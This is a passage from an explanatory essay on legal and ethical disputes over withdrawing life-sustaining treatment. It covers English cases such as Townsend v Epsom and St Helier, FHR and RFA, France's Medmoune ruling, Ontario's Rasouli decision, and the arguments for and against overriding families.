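Charlie's parents later campaigned to change the law. The MP Bambos Charalambous introduced a bill in March 2020, and Baroness Finlay, a palliative care doctor, proposed an amendment to the Health and Care Bill in 2022. According to the Catholic Herald's *Charlie's Law bid to let parents seek care overseas*, the plan included mediation, further medical opinions and legal aid. It would also have let judges stop parents from taking a child to a reputable hospital abroad only if there was a significant risk of harm.

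That last provision was dropped. The Lords defeated the government by 112 votes to 107, but according to PoliticsHome, the version they backed expressly left the best interests principle unchanged. The government then rejected that version too and agreed to an independent review, which it commissioned from the Nuffield Council.

The review drew on surveys of 300 professionals and interviews with ten parents. It described the debate over the legal test as inconclusive, and none of its 16 recommendations would change the test. Most concerned how hospitals and courts treat families. For example, the review recommended that parents normally get their child's medical records within a week of asking, and be told within three days if a hospital decides to go to court. One mother had received court papers the night before a hearing. The review also proposed that officials consider borrowing from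 the Family Drug and Alcohol Courts, where parents talk to the judge directly, without lawyers present.

Ministers accepted parts of this. In January 2024, a minister told the Lords that a taskforce had a chair and an agreed membership, that NHS England had introduced regional "conflict champions" and online training, and that the Ministry of Justice would hold a round table on less adversarial courts (Parallel Parliament, 2024). He also said that legal aid was now automatically available in these cases. There appears to be no later public account of the taskforce's work. In January 2026, the Lords debated an amendment on critically ill children, but it was about what keeps parents from their child's bedside (Parallel Parliament, *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill*, 2026), and best interests remains the test in England.

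### Mediation

In mediation, a neutral person helps the family and the doctors understand each other and look for an agreement. Finlay wanted mediation to be available in every serious dispute because, as she told the Lords, "we must do better than rush to the courts" (Parallel Parliament, *Health and Care Bill*, 2022).

There is little evidence that mediation works. Professionals in the Nuffield Council's surveys were broadly positive, though 16% had found mediation unhelpful, and some said it usually came too late, after trust had gone. None of the ten parents interviewed had been through it. Some had wanted it but were never offered it, while others had declined because the hospital presented it as a way to "bring them round to the doctors' way of thinking". Another parent quoted in the review said that mediation was the first time the medical team had listened, and that the family could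 then let go. The review did not compare families who had mediation with similar families who had not, so it cannot show whether mediation keeps disputes out of court. The University of Reading's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics report shows need for more mediation research* also calls for better evidence.

The review found little support for making mediation compulsory, and researchers warned that doing so could delay a child's access to a judge. Some disputes also allow no compromise. Cave and Nottingham point out that Charlie's hospital could only allow the therapy or withdraw the ventilator. Mediation may still help with smaller questions. After Charlie's parents had accepted that he would die, they and the hospital went back to the High Court because they could not agree on where he should die.

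## Can doctors stop an adult's treatment without a court?

An English hospital normally asks a judge before it ends a child's treatment against the parents' wishes. It is less clear whether it has to do so when the patient is an adult. No patient can make a doctor give a treatment that the doctor thinks inappropriate, and no English court will order it. But under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, any act or decision on behalf of an adult who lacks the capacity to decide must be in that person's best interests, and the Court of Protection rules on disputes about those interests. When doctors stop an unconscious man's dialysis, they may be deciding on his behalf, in which case a judge can review the decision. Or they may be declining to offer a treatment, as they could with any patient.

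### What a court cannot order

Leslie Burke had a degenerative disease that would eventually leave him aware but unable to communicate, and he feared that doctors would then stop his tube feeding. He won in the High Court in 2004, but the Court of Appeal overturned the ruling a year later in *Burke v General Medical Council*. It held that a patient may refuse any treatment offered but cannot insist on one that the doctor considers inappropriate. To reassure him, the judges said that a doctor who deliberately ended a competent patient's life by stopping tube feeding that the patient wanted would be guilty of murder. But once a patient lost capacity, treatment would depend on the patient's best interests.

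In *Aintree v James* (2013), the Supreme Court considered what this means for a patient who can no longer decide. David James was in intensive care with repeated infections, and his hospital wanted permission to withhold resuscitation and other treatments if he got worse. His family objected. Lady Hale held that a treatment is futile only if it does not work or brings the patient no benefit, and that it may be worthwhile if it can restore a life the patient would value, even one with serious disabilities. But she also confirmed that a judge cannot order a doctor to give a treatment, just as the patient could not.

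The Supreme Court extended this principle to funding in *N v ACCG* (2017). The parents of a severely disabled man wanted the NHS to pay for carers so that he could visit them at home, and the responsible NHS body refused. The court held that a judge deciding for someone without capacity can choose only among the options available to that person.

*Clinicians or Court*, an article by the law firm Weightmans, sets out the usual reading of these cases. Clinicians first decide which treatments to offer. A patient with capacity then chooses among them or refuses them all. If the patient lacks capacity, someone else chooses in the patient's best interests. On this reading, a family can dispute the best-interests choice in the Court of Protection, but not the clinicians' decision about which treatments to offer.

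This gives hospitals a strong reason to describe their decisions as clinical. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2025, 2026), a newsletter by barristers who specialise in these cases, follows the resulting disputes. The 2025 issue covers YD, a man in a permanent vegetative state whose hospital had not claimed that tube feeding was clinically inappropriate. The judge therefore had to consider YD's best interests, and refused to approve withdrawal. If the hospital had made that claim, YD's condition would have been the same, but according to 39 Essex Chambers, the court could have examined the hospital's reasons without being able to require the feeding to continue.

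### Robert Barnor

Robert Barnor, a 68-year-old married man with five adult children, collapsed after a stroke in April 2025. Further strokes caused extensive, irreversible brain damage, and he never regained consciousness. He already had chronic kidney disease and now needed dialysis. Doctors tried to wean him off it but failed, and in late 2025 he was still having it twice a week through a tunnelled line, a long-term tube into a large vein.

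His doctors all agreed that he had no prospect of meaningful neurological recovery. His family thought he was responding to them. According to New Law Journal's *Court of Appeal rules on clinical decisions & mental capacity*, the family said he squeezed his wife's hand, reacted to music and blinked on request. Reports by three independent specialists in October and November 2025 supported the hospital, but Weightmans note that the family say they did not see them at the time.

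The patient's long-term dialysis line became blocked on 30 January 2026. Doctors put a temporary catheter in his groin and decided not to insert another long-term line. They told the family on 6 February. When the family's solicitor asked for dialysis to continue, the NHS trust that ran the hospital replied that it had made "a clinical decision" and that he would probably die within days. The trust did not go to court itself because it believed there was no best interests decision for a judge to make, according to Local Government Lawyer.

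One of his daughters, Lesley Barnor Townsend, applied to the Court of Protection on Friday 13 February. The following Tuesday, Mrs Justice Theis refused her permission to bring the case because the doctors were no longer offering dialysis, so the court had no option to consider. According to the Court of Protection's *Lesley Townsend v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust*, staff had by then removed the temporary catheter, and the blocked line remained only because removing it required surgery.

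The daughter appealed. On 20 February the Court of Appeal declined to order dialysis in the meantime, after the trust said it had no practical way to restart the treatment. Three days later the judges allowed her appeal and sent the case back for a best interests hearing on 27 February. Her father died that morning, before the hearing began.

### "No carve out"

Lord Justice Baker gave the court's reasons on 3 March. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Is there space for clinical decision-making in relation to incapacitated adults?*, a post on a barrister's blog, quotes them at length. Baker wrote that any decision about the treatment of an adult without capacity must be a best interests decision, and that there is "no carve out for 'clinical decisions.'" If the family, the treating team and any second-opinion doctors agree that life-sustaining treatment should stop, it can stop without a judge,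 as the Supreme Court held in 2018. If they disagree and cannot settle it by discussion or mediation, the NHS body that commissions the patient's care must apply to the Court of Protection and pay for the case. The hospital cannot pre-empt the court by stopping treatment on clinical grounds.

Baker kept the old rule that no court can compel a doctor to give treatment the doctor considers inappropriate. A judge could therefore find that dialysis was in a patient's best interests and still be unable to order it. Baker expected judges to agree with the doctors in many cases, perhaps most, and sometimes very quickly.

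A hearing can be useful even if the judge has no power to order treatment. The doctors have to produce their evidence and the family can test it, which might have mattered to relatives who had not seen three specialists' reports. If the judge sides with the family, the hospital may reconsider, or another hospital may take the patient. Barnor's case also shows why the word "clinical" needs some scrutiny. Dialysis was clearing his blood as intended, but his doctors thought it inappropriate because he would never wake up. That is partly a value judgement, as it was for Helga Wanglie's doctors.

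### The case against the ruling

The trust had argued that Theis was right. So had the Official Solicitor, who usually represents people without capacity but was assisting the court in this case. Many lawyers agreed. Capsticks, a firm that advises NHS bodies, wrote that the judgment appears to confuse clinical discretion with best interests.

The main legal complaint is that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions. Mental Capacity Law and Policy points to *N v ACCG*, under which people who lack capacity should get no less than others but cannot use best interests to demand more. It also points to *AVS v A NHS Foundation Trust*, a 2011 Court of Appeal decision that Baker did not mention. In that case, a man with Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease needed a new pump to deliver an experimental drug to his brain. The judges refused his brother a trial about the man's best interests when no doctor was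 in a position to provide the treatment.

The conflict with *N v ACCG* is narrower than it looks. Lady Hale held there that a judge could cut short a case that would serve no purpose, not that the Court of Protection had no jurisdiction. Baker relied on her when he suggested a shortened process, but he went further by saying that it is difficult to imagine properly refusing a family's first application. *AVS* is harder to reconcile with his approach. The judges in that case thought a hearing pointless if nobody would act on the result, and Baker required one in much the same situation. He might have distinguished a treatment already under way from one that nobody had agreed to start, but he did not discuss the case.

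His wording is also very broad, covering "all decisions about incapacitated adults". Weightmans ask whether a family could now go to court over a cancer drug that the NHS will not fund, a bed in intensive care, or antibiotics for a virus. A judge who must consider only one patient's interests is badly placed to allocate intensive care beds. The Supreme Court could answer this objection by limiting the rule to the withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment, which is all that Barnor's family needed.

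Weightmans also think the rule is unfair to patients with capacity. If doctors refuse such a patient dialysis, she cannot ask a judge to decide whether it would be best for her, but an unconscious patient's family can ask this on his behalf. One answer is that she can question the doctors, look for another hospital and leave, while he can do none of these things. His family also gains only a hearing, since the court could not order dialysis for either patient.

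Hospitals that want to avoid court may also give patients treatment they believe is harmful. Weightmans cite an earlier case, GUP, in which Mr Justice Hayden criticised doctors for agreeing to give fluids at a family's insistence when this hurt the patient. Baker acknowledged "grave concerns" among professionals about the procedure and the resources used to treat patients with prolonged disorders of consciousness, who have been awake for more than four weeks with little or no awareness. He suggested that a new code of practice might introduce a different approach. But a code can only reflect the law, as Mental Capacity Law and Policy points out, so judges or Parliament would have to make the change.

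### What the Supreme Court will decide

The UK Supreme Court gave both sides permission to appeal on 29 June 2026. Its case summary, *Townsend (Respondent) v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust (Appellant)*, lists the hearing for 12 and 13 January 2027, though dates can change.

The issue in the trust's appeal is whether an NHS commissioning body must apply to the Court of Protection when a family wants a treatment that the doctors are not offering because they have concluded it is clinically inappropriate. This question is narrower than whether every clinical decision is a best interests decision. The justices could hold that the NHS has no duty to start proceedings and still allow families to start them.

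The daughter's cross-appeal asks whether the Court of Appeal should have ordered interim relief, in this case continued dialysis until the best interests hearing. Baker had refused because such an order would in effect have compelled the doctors to treat. For a patient on dialysis, this question may matter more than the trust's, because a right to a hearing is of little use to someone who is likely to die before it takes place. Barnor died ten days after Theis first ruled.

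If the trust wins outright, families could still challenge a refusal to treat by judicial review, in which a judge considers whether the decision was lawful. Weightmans call this a very high bar, and a successful challenge might only require the doctors to decide again. For now, the Court of Appeal's ruling binds the Court of Protection. Weightmans advised in the spring that clinicians need not change their whole approach before an appeal, but a hospital that stops disputed treatment without applying to court is relying on the Supreme Court to agree.

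### FHR and RFA

Barnor never had his best interests hearing, but a case from August 2026 gives an idea of what one involves. The patient, whom the court called FHR, was 28 and had suffered a catastrophic brain injury during a suicide attempt in January 2020. He was blind, mostly paralysed and fed by tube. Carers had to clear his airway with deep suction about every half hour, and his limbs were stiffening. He had lived at home with carers until April 2025. The dispute had by then led to three sets of court proceedings, mostly about where he should live, and it was late in the third before anyone directly asked whether his treatment should continue. An appeal judge called the delay "egregious".

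Mr Justice McKendrick heard the case over four days and ruled on 26 August that tube feeding was no longer in FHR's best interests. FHR's parents and sister wanted it to continue. According to Solicitor News' *Court Rules Treatment Should Stop for Man in Prolonged Disorder of Consciousness*, the NHS body responsible for him, the jointly appointed expert on best interests and the Official Solicitor all thought it should stop. A best interests meeting in March, chaired by an independent palliative care consultant, had favoured continuing so that staff could optimise his care and he could go home. But 39 Essex Chambers report that the chair told the judge this conclusion was provisional and that the decision was for the court.

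Much of the evidence was about whether FHR was in a vegetative state or minimally conscious, which means showing slight but real signs of awareness. Clinicians had assessed him 37 times with three different tools. The expert on awareness concluded in January that he was in a vegetative state, then changed her mind after he shed tears twice and smiled once when his family was there. McKendrick thought these were reflexes and wrote that "love has the power to impair our objectivity." He asked how FHR could cry when his father spoke of Allah, or smile at the mention of his football team, but not put out his tongue when asked.

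McKendrick found that FHR was probably in a permanent vegetative state, but that the diagnosis made no difference. If FHR was minimally conscious, the case for stopping treatment might even be stronger, because he would be more aware of his pain and of "the futility of his existence". Families often see any sign of awareness as a reason to continue treatment, and 39 Essex Chambers expect lawyers to use this argument against them.

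The argument is sound about pain. If a man can feel repeated deep suctioning and nothing pleasant, more awareness makes his life worse. But recognising that one's existence is futile takes far more thought than anyone had detected in FHR. And if he was aware enough to suffer, he may also have been aware enough to take some comfort from his father's voice. McKendrick answered that he had reliable evidence that FHR felt pain and none that he felt pleasure. That depends on treating FHR's smile and tears as reflexes, which is harder if one assumes, for the sake of argument, that he was conscious.

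FHR's own wishes were also uncertain. His mother produced a fatwa, a religious ruling, that withdrawing food and fluids was not permissible. His father said that a young man who took pride in his appearance and independence would have found such dependence very hard to accept, but that his son's faith was also important. He could not say that his son would want to go on living like this. McKendrick accepted that FHR would have wanted to live and die within the teaching of Islam, but would not speculate about whether he would have wanted to continue in his present state. A court required to apply substituted judgement would have had to decide that question, including how much weight a believer would give to the fatwa.

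The same judge reached the opposite result in a case that Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *The Court of Protection, medical treatment, and challenges to received wisdom* (2026) reported in November. RFA, a 60-year-old woman, was minimally conscious and depended on others for nearly everything. But she was not in pain, followed her husband and daughter with her eyes, and responded to Robbie Williams, one of her favourite singers. McKendrick allowed her tube feeding to continue "by a fine margin", as her husband, her daughter and the Official Solicitor had asked. He gave little weight to what people say about a relative's character, including the word "fighter", which the homeless man's son had also relied on. He wrote that being remembered as a fighter is very different from being content to live without being able to say yes or no.

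### A written request to be kept alive

Unlike these English patients, A.M., a Frenchman, had left written instructions. In June 2020 he wrote by hand that he wanted doctors to keep him alive artificially even if he permanently lost consciousness. On 18 May 2022, when he was 44, a vehicle he was repairing ran over him. His heart stopped, and his brain went without oxygen for seven minutes.

According to Tan (2026) in *Medmoune v France*, his doctors told the family on 1 June that they had decided to stop life support. They wrongly recorded that he had left no advance directive. A court in Lille suspended the decision a week later. The doctors repeated the procedure and on 15 July reached the same conclusion, with ten signatures, two of them from independent doctors. This time they considered his directive but rejected it as "manifestly inappropriate" and inconsistent with his medical situation.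 The Lille court and then the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, refused to intervene. Doctors stopped treatment on 26 December 2022, and he died the same day.

His wife and sisters took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. They argued that a right to refuse treatment must come with a right to continue it, and that "manifestly inappropriate" was so vague that doctors could override almost any request. On 5 February 2026 the court unanimously found no breach of the right to life. *Affaire Medmoune c. France* (2026) notes that French advance directives are central to the treatment decision but not absolutely binding, and that each state may choose how much force to give them.

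The judges relied on several safeguards in French law:

- A directive binds the doctor in principle, and the doctor can depart from it only in an emergency, while assessing the patient, or if it is manifestly inappropriate or does not fit the medical situation.
- Before overriding it, the doctor must consult the care team and at least one other doctor who is neither a superior nor a subordinate.
- The doctor must record the reasons and tell the family, or a person the patient chose, in time for them to go to court.
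- A judge must rule within 48 hours of an urgent application, can suspend the decision, and can order a medical report.

The judge reviews the decision to stop treatment itself as well as the paperwork. Under French law, doctors may stop treatment that amounts to "unreasonable obstinacy", meaning that it is useless, disproportionate or only maintains life artificially. The Conseil d'État has held that irreversible unconsciousness is not enough by itself, so the doctor must consider each patient's circumstances, especially what the patient wanted. The first Lille ruling shows that judges can catch a real mistake, but the correction only gave A.M. more time, because the doctors then considered his directive and overrode it.

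France's Constitutional Council had defended the power to override directives by arguing that people write them before they face the situation itself. That justifies caution about a vague request, but it is a weak argument here because A.M. had described permanent unconsciousness and asked for treatment anyway, and nobody learns from experience what permanent unconsciousness is like. The same doubt would apply to people who refuse treatment in advance. The better ground for the ruling is the difference between refusing treatment and demanding it. On this point, the European Court quoted Council of Europe guidance that autonomy gives no right to every treatment a patient requests.

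Critics of the Townsend ruling cite *Medmoune* because it leaves doctors room for clinical judgement. It shows that England may do the same without breaching the Convention, but not that it must, since the Convention sets a minimum and a state can protect patients more. The cases differ most clearly over who has to go to court. In Townsend, Baker put that duty on the NHS, while in France the family has to apply. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Withdrawing clinically inappropriate life-sustaining treatment* observes that the Strasbourg judges appeared content with the French arrangement.

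### Ontario requires consent

In Ontario, doctors need permission to take a patient off life support. Hassan Rasouli developed a brain infection after surgery in Toronto in 2010, and doctors put him on a ventilator and a feeding tube. They diagnosed a persistent vegetative state and wanted to withdraw life support, but his wife, who made decisions for him, would not agree. After later tests, doctors changed the diagnosis to a minimally conscious state.

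In *Cuthbertson v Rasouli* (2013), the doctors argued that they did not need consent to end treatment that had no medical benefit. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected this by five votes to two. Ontario's Health Care Consent Act defines treatment as anything done for a health-related purpose, and Chief Justice McLachlin held that this covered both keeping Rasouli alive and the steps involved in withdrawing life support. The dissenting judges thought the Act protects a right to refuse treatment and was not meant to let anyone insist on it.

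A doctor who believes a surrogate is wrongly refusing consent can apply to the Consent and Capacity Board, an independent tribunal, which must begin a hearing within a week. The board asks whether the patient, while capable, expressed a wish that applies to the current situation. If so, the surrogate must follow it. Otherwise the surrogate must act in the patient's best interests, which include the patient's values as well as the medical outlook. If the surrogate has not done so, the board can direct the surrogate to consent to withdrawal, and has done this over families' objections. Either side can appeal to a court.

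Ontario doctors therefore have to continue life support until they win their case, whereas English judges say they cannot order doctors to do so. The protection depends on the wording of one province's statute, and it is weaker for treatment that has not begun. In 2019 an Ontario judge held that doctors had not needed consent to withhold resuscitation from a dying man.

A.M.'s note would probably have been decisive in Ontario, because he had foreseen his situation and stated what he wanted. In England it would have been strong evidence of his wishes, but a judge could still have found that treatment was not in his best interests. A Texas hospital could have refused the request after its committee had met and 25 days had passed.

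| | Who decides if the family objects | Test | What a court or tribunal can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | The hospital's ethics committee | Whether treatment is medically inappropriate, without judging quality of life | Extend the 25 days if a transfer is reasonably likely |
| England | The Court of Protection, subject to the Supreme Court's ruling in Townsend | The patient's best interests | Rule on best interests, but not order doctors to treat |
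| France | The doctor in charge, after consulting the team and an outside doctor | Whether treatment is unreasonable obstinacy | Suspend the doctor's decision |
| Ontario | The surrogate, unless doctors go to the Consent and Capacity Board | The patient's applicable wishes, otherwise best interests | Uphold the surrogate's refusal or direct consent to withdrawal |

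## What justifies overriding a family, and what counts against it?

Ontario law favours families in these disputes, while Texas law favours hospitals. Which arrangement is fairer depends on moral arguments that courts and legislatures rarely spell out. People who support overriding families in some cases cite the patient's suffering, the professional integrity of doctors and nurses, the patient's own wishes, and the needs of other patients.

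### Suffering without benefit

Robert Fine defended the Texas Act with the case of a man he called Mr J, which Fiester (2024), in *Surrogate Wars*, quotes at length. Mr J was 82 and had advanced dementia, heart failure and kidney failure. He had spent two years in bed in a nursing home with a feeding tube, and went by ambulance to dialysis three times a week. In hospital with pneumonia, he moaned and grimaced, which the palliative care team took as signs of pain. His family did not believe he was in pain, refused pain relief for him and wanted doctors to "do everything". The argument for overriding them runs:

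1. A surrogate may not make a patient suffer unless the treatment brings the patient a benefit that outweighs the suffering.
2. Mr J's treatment makes him suffer.
3. It brings him no such benefit, because he will never recover enough to live free of hospitals or enjoy being alive.
4. His doctors may therefore stop it.

The Texas Catholic Conference of Bishops' *Statement on Texas Advance Directives Act Dispute Resolution Process* makes a similar argument and calls some medical interventions "violence to the human body".

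Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise. The third is a value judgement, and Fiester points out that by another standard Mr J's treatment was a success. He came off the ventilator within a week, and had twice before recovered enough to leave hospital. The second premise is open to the objection that doctors can treat pain without ending a life. The family's refusal of pain relief was an excellent reason to overrule that refusal, and perhaps to look for another surrogate, but it did not settle whether dialysis should continue. Fine's supporters can answer that tubes, needles and ambulance journeys are burdens too, and that enough sedation to mask them may keep the patient from ever being awake. That is true of some patients, so doctors have to show what this patient feels and why they cannot relieve it.

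Truog warns that doctors use the word "suffering" too freely. When a child enters intensive care, staff assure the parents that drugs will prevent suffering. Weeks later, when the same staff recommend withdrawal, they may say that the child has "already suffered so much". Truog admits he has said such things himself. In many disputes, he writes, the patient is so brain-damaged or so deeply sedated that suffering is unlikely. Fine described Mr J as "either suffering or unable to appreciate any joy in being alive". If only the second half is true, his doctors need a reason other than suffering to stop treatment.

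### Professional integrity

The ethicist Howard Brody argued in the 1990s that a doctor's professional integrity limits what patients and families can demand. CBHD's essay finds the same idea in Edmund Pellegrino, a physician and philosopher who held that medicine has a morality of its own, whether or not doctors accept it. The argument can be put this way:

1. Medicine has its own purposes, such as healing and relieving suffering, and a doctor is more than a means of carrying out other people's wishes.
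2. A doctor who gives treatment that serves none of these purposes acts against the values of the profession.
3. Nobody should have to do that because a family asks.
4. Doctors may therefore refuse.

American legislators have largely accepted this conclusion. According to *US State Statutes Addressing Unilateral Clinician Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment*, 49 of 51 statutes let clinicians decline to start or continue at least one form of life-sustaining treatment, and 34 allow them to do so for reasons of conscience.

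Many staff feel that they are acting against their values. Wilkinson (2017), in *Conscientious Non-objection in Intensive Care*, cites a survey in Europe and Israel suggesting that, on a given day, as many as 27% of intensive care nurses and doctors were giving at least one patient treatment they believed was wrong. Truog quotes a nurse who often thought of her job as "keeping dead people alive" and dreaded coming to work. The Texas bishops add that nearly a quarter of intensive care nurses have symptoms of post-traumatic stress. But these nurses also see many deaths and emergencies, so that figure doesn't measure how much of the harm comes from disputed treatment.

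Wilkinson accepts that hospitals may have to accommodate staff who object to giving a treatment, but he argues that doctors should not object when the treatment is lawful and their colleagues would give it. In one intensive care unit, some doctors limited treatment fifteen times as often as others, and the choice depended more on who was in charge than on the patient's diagnosis or other illnesses, yet a patient's survival should not depend on which doctor is on duty. Wilkinson also thinks that a doctor whose colleagues disagree should take seriously the possibility of being wrong and follow the patient's values. Refusing also leaves the work to others. In 2008, three doctors reportedly refused to care for Samuel Golubchuk, an 84-year-old with brain damage and multiple organ failure whose family wanted treatment to continue, and other doctors had to take their place.

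Defenders of the integrity argument can reply that Wilkinson's case covers only treatment that some doctors are willing to give. If every hospital has refused, the objection to treatment is no longer one doctor's alone. But integrity most clearly justifies stepping aside, and a hospital that stops the ventilator does much more than that. The argument is strongest when nobody will take over, because staff must then either continue against their convictions or let the patient die. Even then, by Veatch and Spicer's reasoning about the social contract, a profession that controls access to ventilators may owe something to people who cannot get one anywhere else.

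### The patient's own wishes

A surrogate has authority only to speak for the patient. If a son demands treatment that his unconscious mother would have refused, he is no longer speaking for her, and doctors who resist him may be defending her choice. CBHD's essay reports that many doctors see their objections this way. Truog wants hospitals to challenge surrogates more readily when the treatment they insist on causes pain.

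It is difficult to know what the patient would have wanted. Fiester cites a study of people who had written advance directives, in which 92.7% wanted limited care at the end of life and only 1.9% wanted everything possible. Fiester concludes that people who want everything rarely write directives. In another study, patients with more conservative religious beliefs placed a higher value on life-sustaining treatment and were less likely to complete a directive, because they thought it undermined God's control over death. Most disputes concern patients without a directive, so the wishes of people who wrote one are a poor guide to how often families who demand everything misrepresent the patient.

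The argument justifies replacing the surrogate or holding a hearing about the patient's wishes, but not a decision based on a doctor's own opinion about which lives are worth living. It can also favour the family, as it would have in the case of A.M., the Frenchman who had asked in writing to be kept alive.

### Shared resources

The argument from stewardship is that beds, staff and money are limited, so it may be fair to give an intensive care bed to a patient who would benefit much more from it, even if the current patient is getting some benefit and wants to stay. This is the only argument for overriding a family that works even when the treatment is good for the patient.

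Most futility policies disclaim rationing as a reason for overriding a family. Truog quotes Schneiderman's explanation that rationing means distributing beneficial treatments among patients, while futility concerns whether a treatment benefits a particular patient. A futile treatment is not worth giving even if it is free. If a hospital refuses a beneficial treatment to save money but calls it futile, it gives the family a medical reason for a financial decision and hides the financial reason they would need to challenge. Choosing between patients in an emergency, such as a pandemic with too few ventilators, is a separate problem.

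Truog thinks money often influences these disputes. If a woman with advanced breast cancer asked for vitamin C, few doctors would object, but most would refuse her a bone marrow transplant, although neither would work. The comparison is imperfect because a transplant is also dangerous. He makes a better point about consistency when he asks why hospitals target patients on ventilators rather than drugs such as Avastin, which could cost $100,000 a year and extended the lives of people with colon cancer by a few months at best.

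The savings may also be small. Truog describes a study of more than 4,000 critically ill patients, of whom 115 had a predicted chance of less than 1% of surviving two months. Stopping their treatment immediately would have saved $1.2 million, or about $10,400 each, with most of the savings coming from 12 patients. These figures date from the early 1990s, and they do not answer the argument about beds. Even if stopping treatment saves no money, continuing it in a full unit may mean turning away someone who could recover. Wilkinson argues that a refusal based on resources should follow an open and consistent policy, not one doctor's conscience. A hospital with such a policy could honestly give limited resources as its reason for refusing, but it would have to apply the policy to every patient, not only to those whose families argue.

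### Who can judge whether a life is worth prolonging?

The main argument against overriding families is about authority:

1. Doctors know more than families about what a treatment will do.
2. Whether the result is worth having is a question of value.
3. Medical training gives doctors no special authority on questions of value.
4. A doctor's belief that a life is not worth prolonging is therefore not enough to override the family.

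Truog has defended this division of labour for decades. In a passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Should the Texas Advanced Directives Act be replicated?*, he defends it on the grounds that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". So facts about a patient's brain do not by themselves entail that her treatment should stop.

The argument shows that doctors lack special authority, but it does not give families unlimited authority. Truog himself would not offer ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs, to a patient whose organs cannot recover. Such a patient would live in something like general anaesthesia, and Truog finds it "hard to imagine any worldview or set of values" that could justify the demand. He admits that there is no clear line between this and the ventilator that kept Sun Hudson alive. Fiester, though, describes families who think life should last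 as long as possible in any condition, and they would have a reason to want ECMO. Truog's limit is therefore also a value judgement, though one that more people share.

Fiester develops the point into an argument from pluralism. She thinks clinicians commonly hold what she calls best interest values, the belief that some lives are worse than death and that a good death happens outside intensive care. A sizeable minority of American families hold life-continuation values, the belief that being alive is always good and that God decides when someone dies. She argues that because both outlooks are coherent and serious, a hospital that enforces best interest values on these families is imposing its own idea of a good life, which a pluralist society should not allow.

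Overriding families' objections would burden some groups more than others. Fiester cites a 2013 Pew survey in which 35% of American adults said they would tell doctors to do everything possible even if they had an incurable disease and were in great pain. The figure was 61% among Black Protestants and 57% among Hispanic Catholics.

Critics can answer that respecting a belief does not oblige other people to act on it. The patient also may not share the belief. Nearly four in ten Black Protestants did not ask for everything, so the group figure is weak evidence of what a particular patient wants. Religious groups are not all on one side, either. The Texas bishops believe that every life has worth but that "we need not cling to this life at all costs", and they defended the state's procedure. These replies are much weaker when there is good evidence that the patient held life-continuation values,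 although staff would still have to provide the treatment.

### Disability, mistakes and trust

Disabled people have particular reason to worry about judgements of quality of life. If most of the people making these decisions are not disabled, and people without disabilities underestimate how good a disabled life can be, they will tend to err towards letting patients die. In a 2021 survey that Fiester cites, 82.4% of American doctors thought people with serious disabilities had a worse quality of life than others. She also cites figures in which only 18% of clinicians imagined they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal cord injury, while 92% of people who had one were glad to be alive.

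One family's account shows how such an attitude could influence an ethics committee. Melvileen Klein told Texas legislators that the doctor chairing the committee asked whether her 91-year-old mother could feed herself, dress herself, stand up, wash and use a bedpan. When Klein said no, the doctor replied, "There, I think we have our answer." After Klein went to court, her mother moved to a nursing home, and the family had eight more months with her.

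People who say they are glad to be alive are conscious, however, so their answers are little evidence about someone who will never be aware again. This makes the argument weak for a patient in a permanent vegetative state, though it is strong for a paralysed patient with pneumonia. Disability campaigners have also disagreed about the Texas law. Not Dead Yet, a disability rights group, published the activist Bob Kafka's reply to Fine's defence of the law, while the Coalition of Texans with Disabilities supported the law in court.

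Another argument for families is that death is irreversible, so a hospital should continue treatment when in doubt. If continuing turns out to be wrong, the hospital can stop later, but it cannot bring a patient back. One objection is that some doubt always remains, so this argument alone would forbid doctors ever to stop, even when the family agrees. Continuing can also do irreversible harm, because any pain the patient endures cannot be undone.

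A simple model shows when waiting makes sense. Let b be the burden of another week of treatment, q the chance that the week will reveal that the prognosis was wrong, and V the value to the patient of the life this would save. Waiting is worthwhile if

qV > b

If the value of recovery (V) is 1,000 units and the burden of waiting on the patient (b) is 5, the hospital should wait as long as the chance of recovery (q) is above 0.5%. If the patient feels nothing, b may be zero, and any real chance of recovery is enough to justify waiting. As weeks pass without change, q normally falls, although Tinslee Lewis's recovery shows that doctors can conclude too soon that it has reached zero.

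The last worry is that overriding families may damage trust. Truog observes that futility disputes most often involve poor and marginalised families, who have been denied good care before or believe they have. Such a family may reasonably suspect that a hospital's decision to stop life support is one more refusal. If the hospital then overrides them, other families may be less willing to believe doctors' prognoses. This is plausible, but Truog does not measure how overriding a family affects trust. Doctors who keep a patient in pain because relatives insist could also lose the trust of people who fear ending up like that. At most, the argument supports overriding families rarely and letting them challenge the decision before people who do not work for the hospital.

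### Treatment for the family's sake

Truog has also argued that doctors may sometimes owe a family treatment that cannot help the patient. First Things' *Thoughtful NEJM Commentary* quotes the opening of his case, in which staff wheeled a small boy into intensive care after an emergency call. The team gave the boy cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) that Truog considered futile. In a longer extract published by the lawyer Wesley Smith (2010), someone in the boy's family thanks Truog afterwards because he can see that "you really tried". Truog concludes that the team did the right thing. He argues that a family's need can justify the attempt if the patient is past being harmed and the attempt will spare the family years of believing that doctors gave up.

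The standard reply comes from Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. On this view, pressing on a dying child's chest to comfort his relatives uses his body for their benefit. Flanigan (2010), in *Performing Futile CPR Revisited*, reports that readers' letters to the *New England Journal of Medicine* leaned towards the view that the attempt was futile. Truog answered that an ethic of treating only the patient was "simplistic". Flanigan had discussed the case with two groups and was amazed that both sided with Truog.

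The word "merely" matters here. A dying mother might accept two more days on a ventilator so that her daughter could reach her bedside, and doctors who arrange this are acting on the mother's values as well as the daughter's. Truog's own example is harder to defend because it involves a small child, who has no such wishes. The argument also depends on the treatment being brief. A family's grief may justify a few minutes of CPR or a few days of ventilation, but it is a poor reason for ten years of intensive care.

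### Can a fair process settle what a definition cannot?

Since these arguments conflict, many doctors and lawyers have turned to procedure. This is the position of the AMA, the five critical-care societies and Fine:

1. Reasonable people disagree about which treatments are worth giving, and no definition of futility will change that.
2. Someone has to decide.
3. People who disagree about the right answer can still accept a decision reached fairly.
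4. A hospital may therefore act on the result of a fair process.

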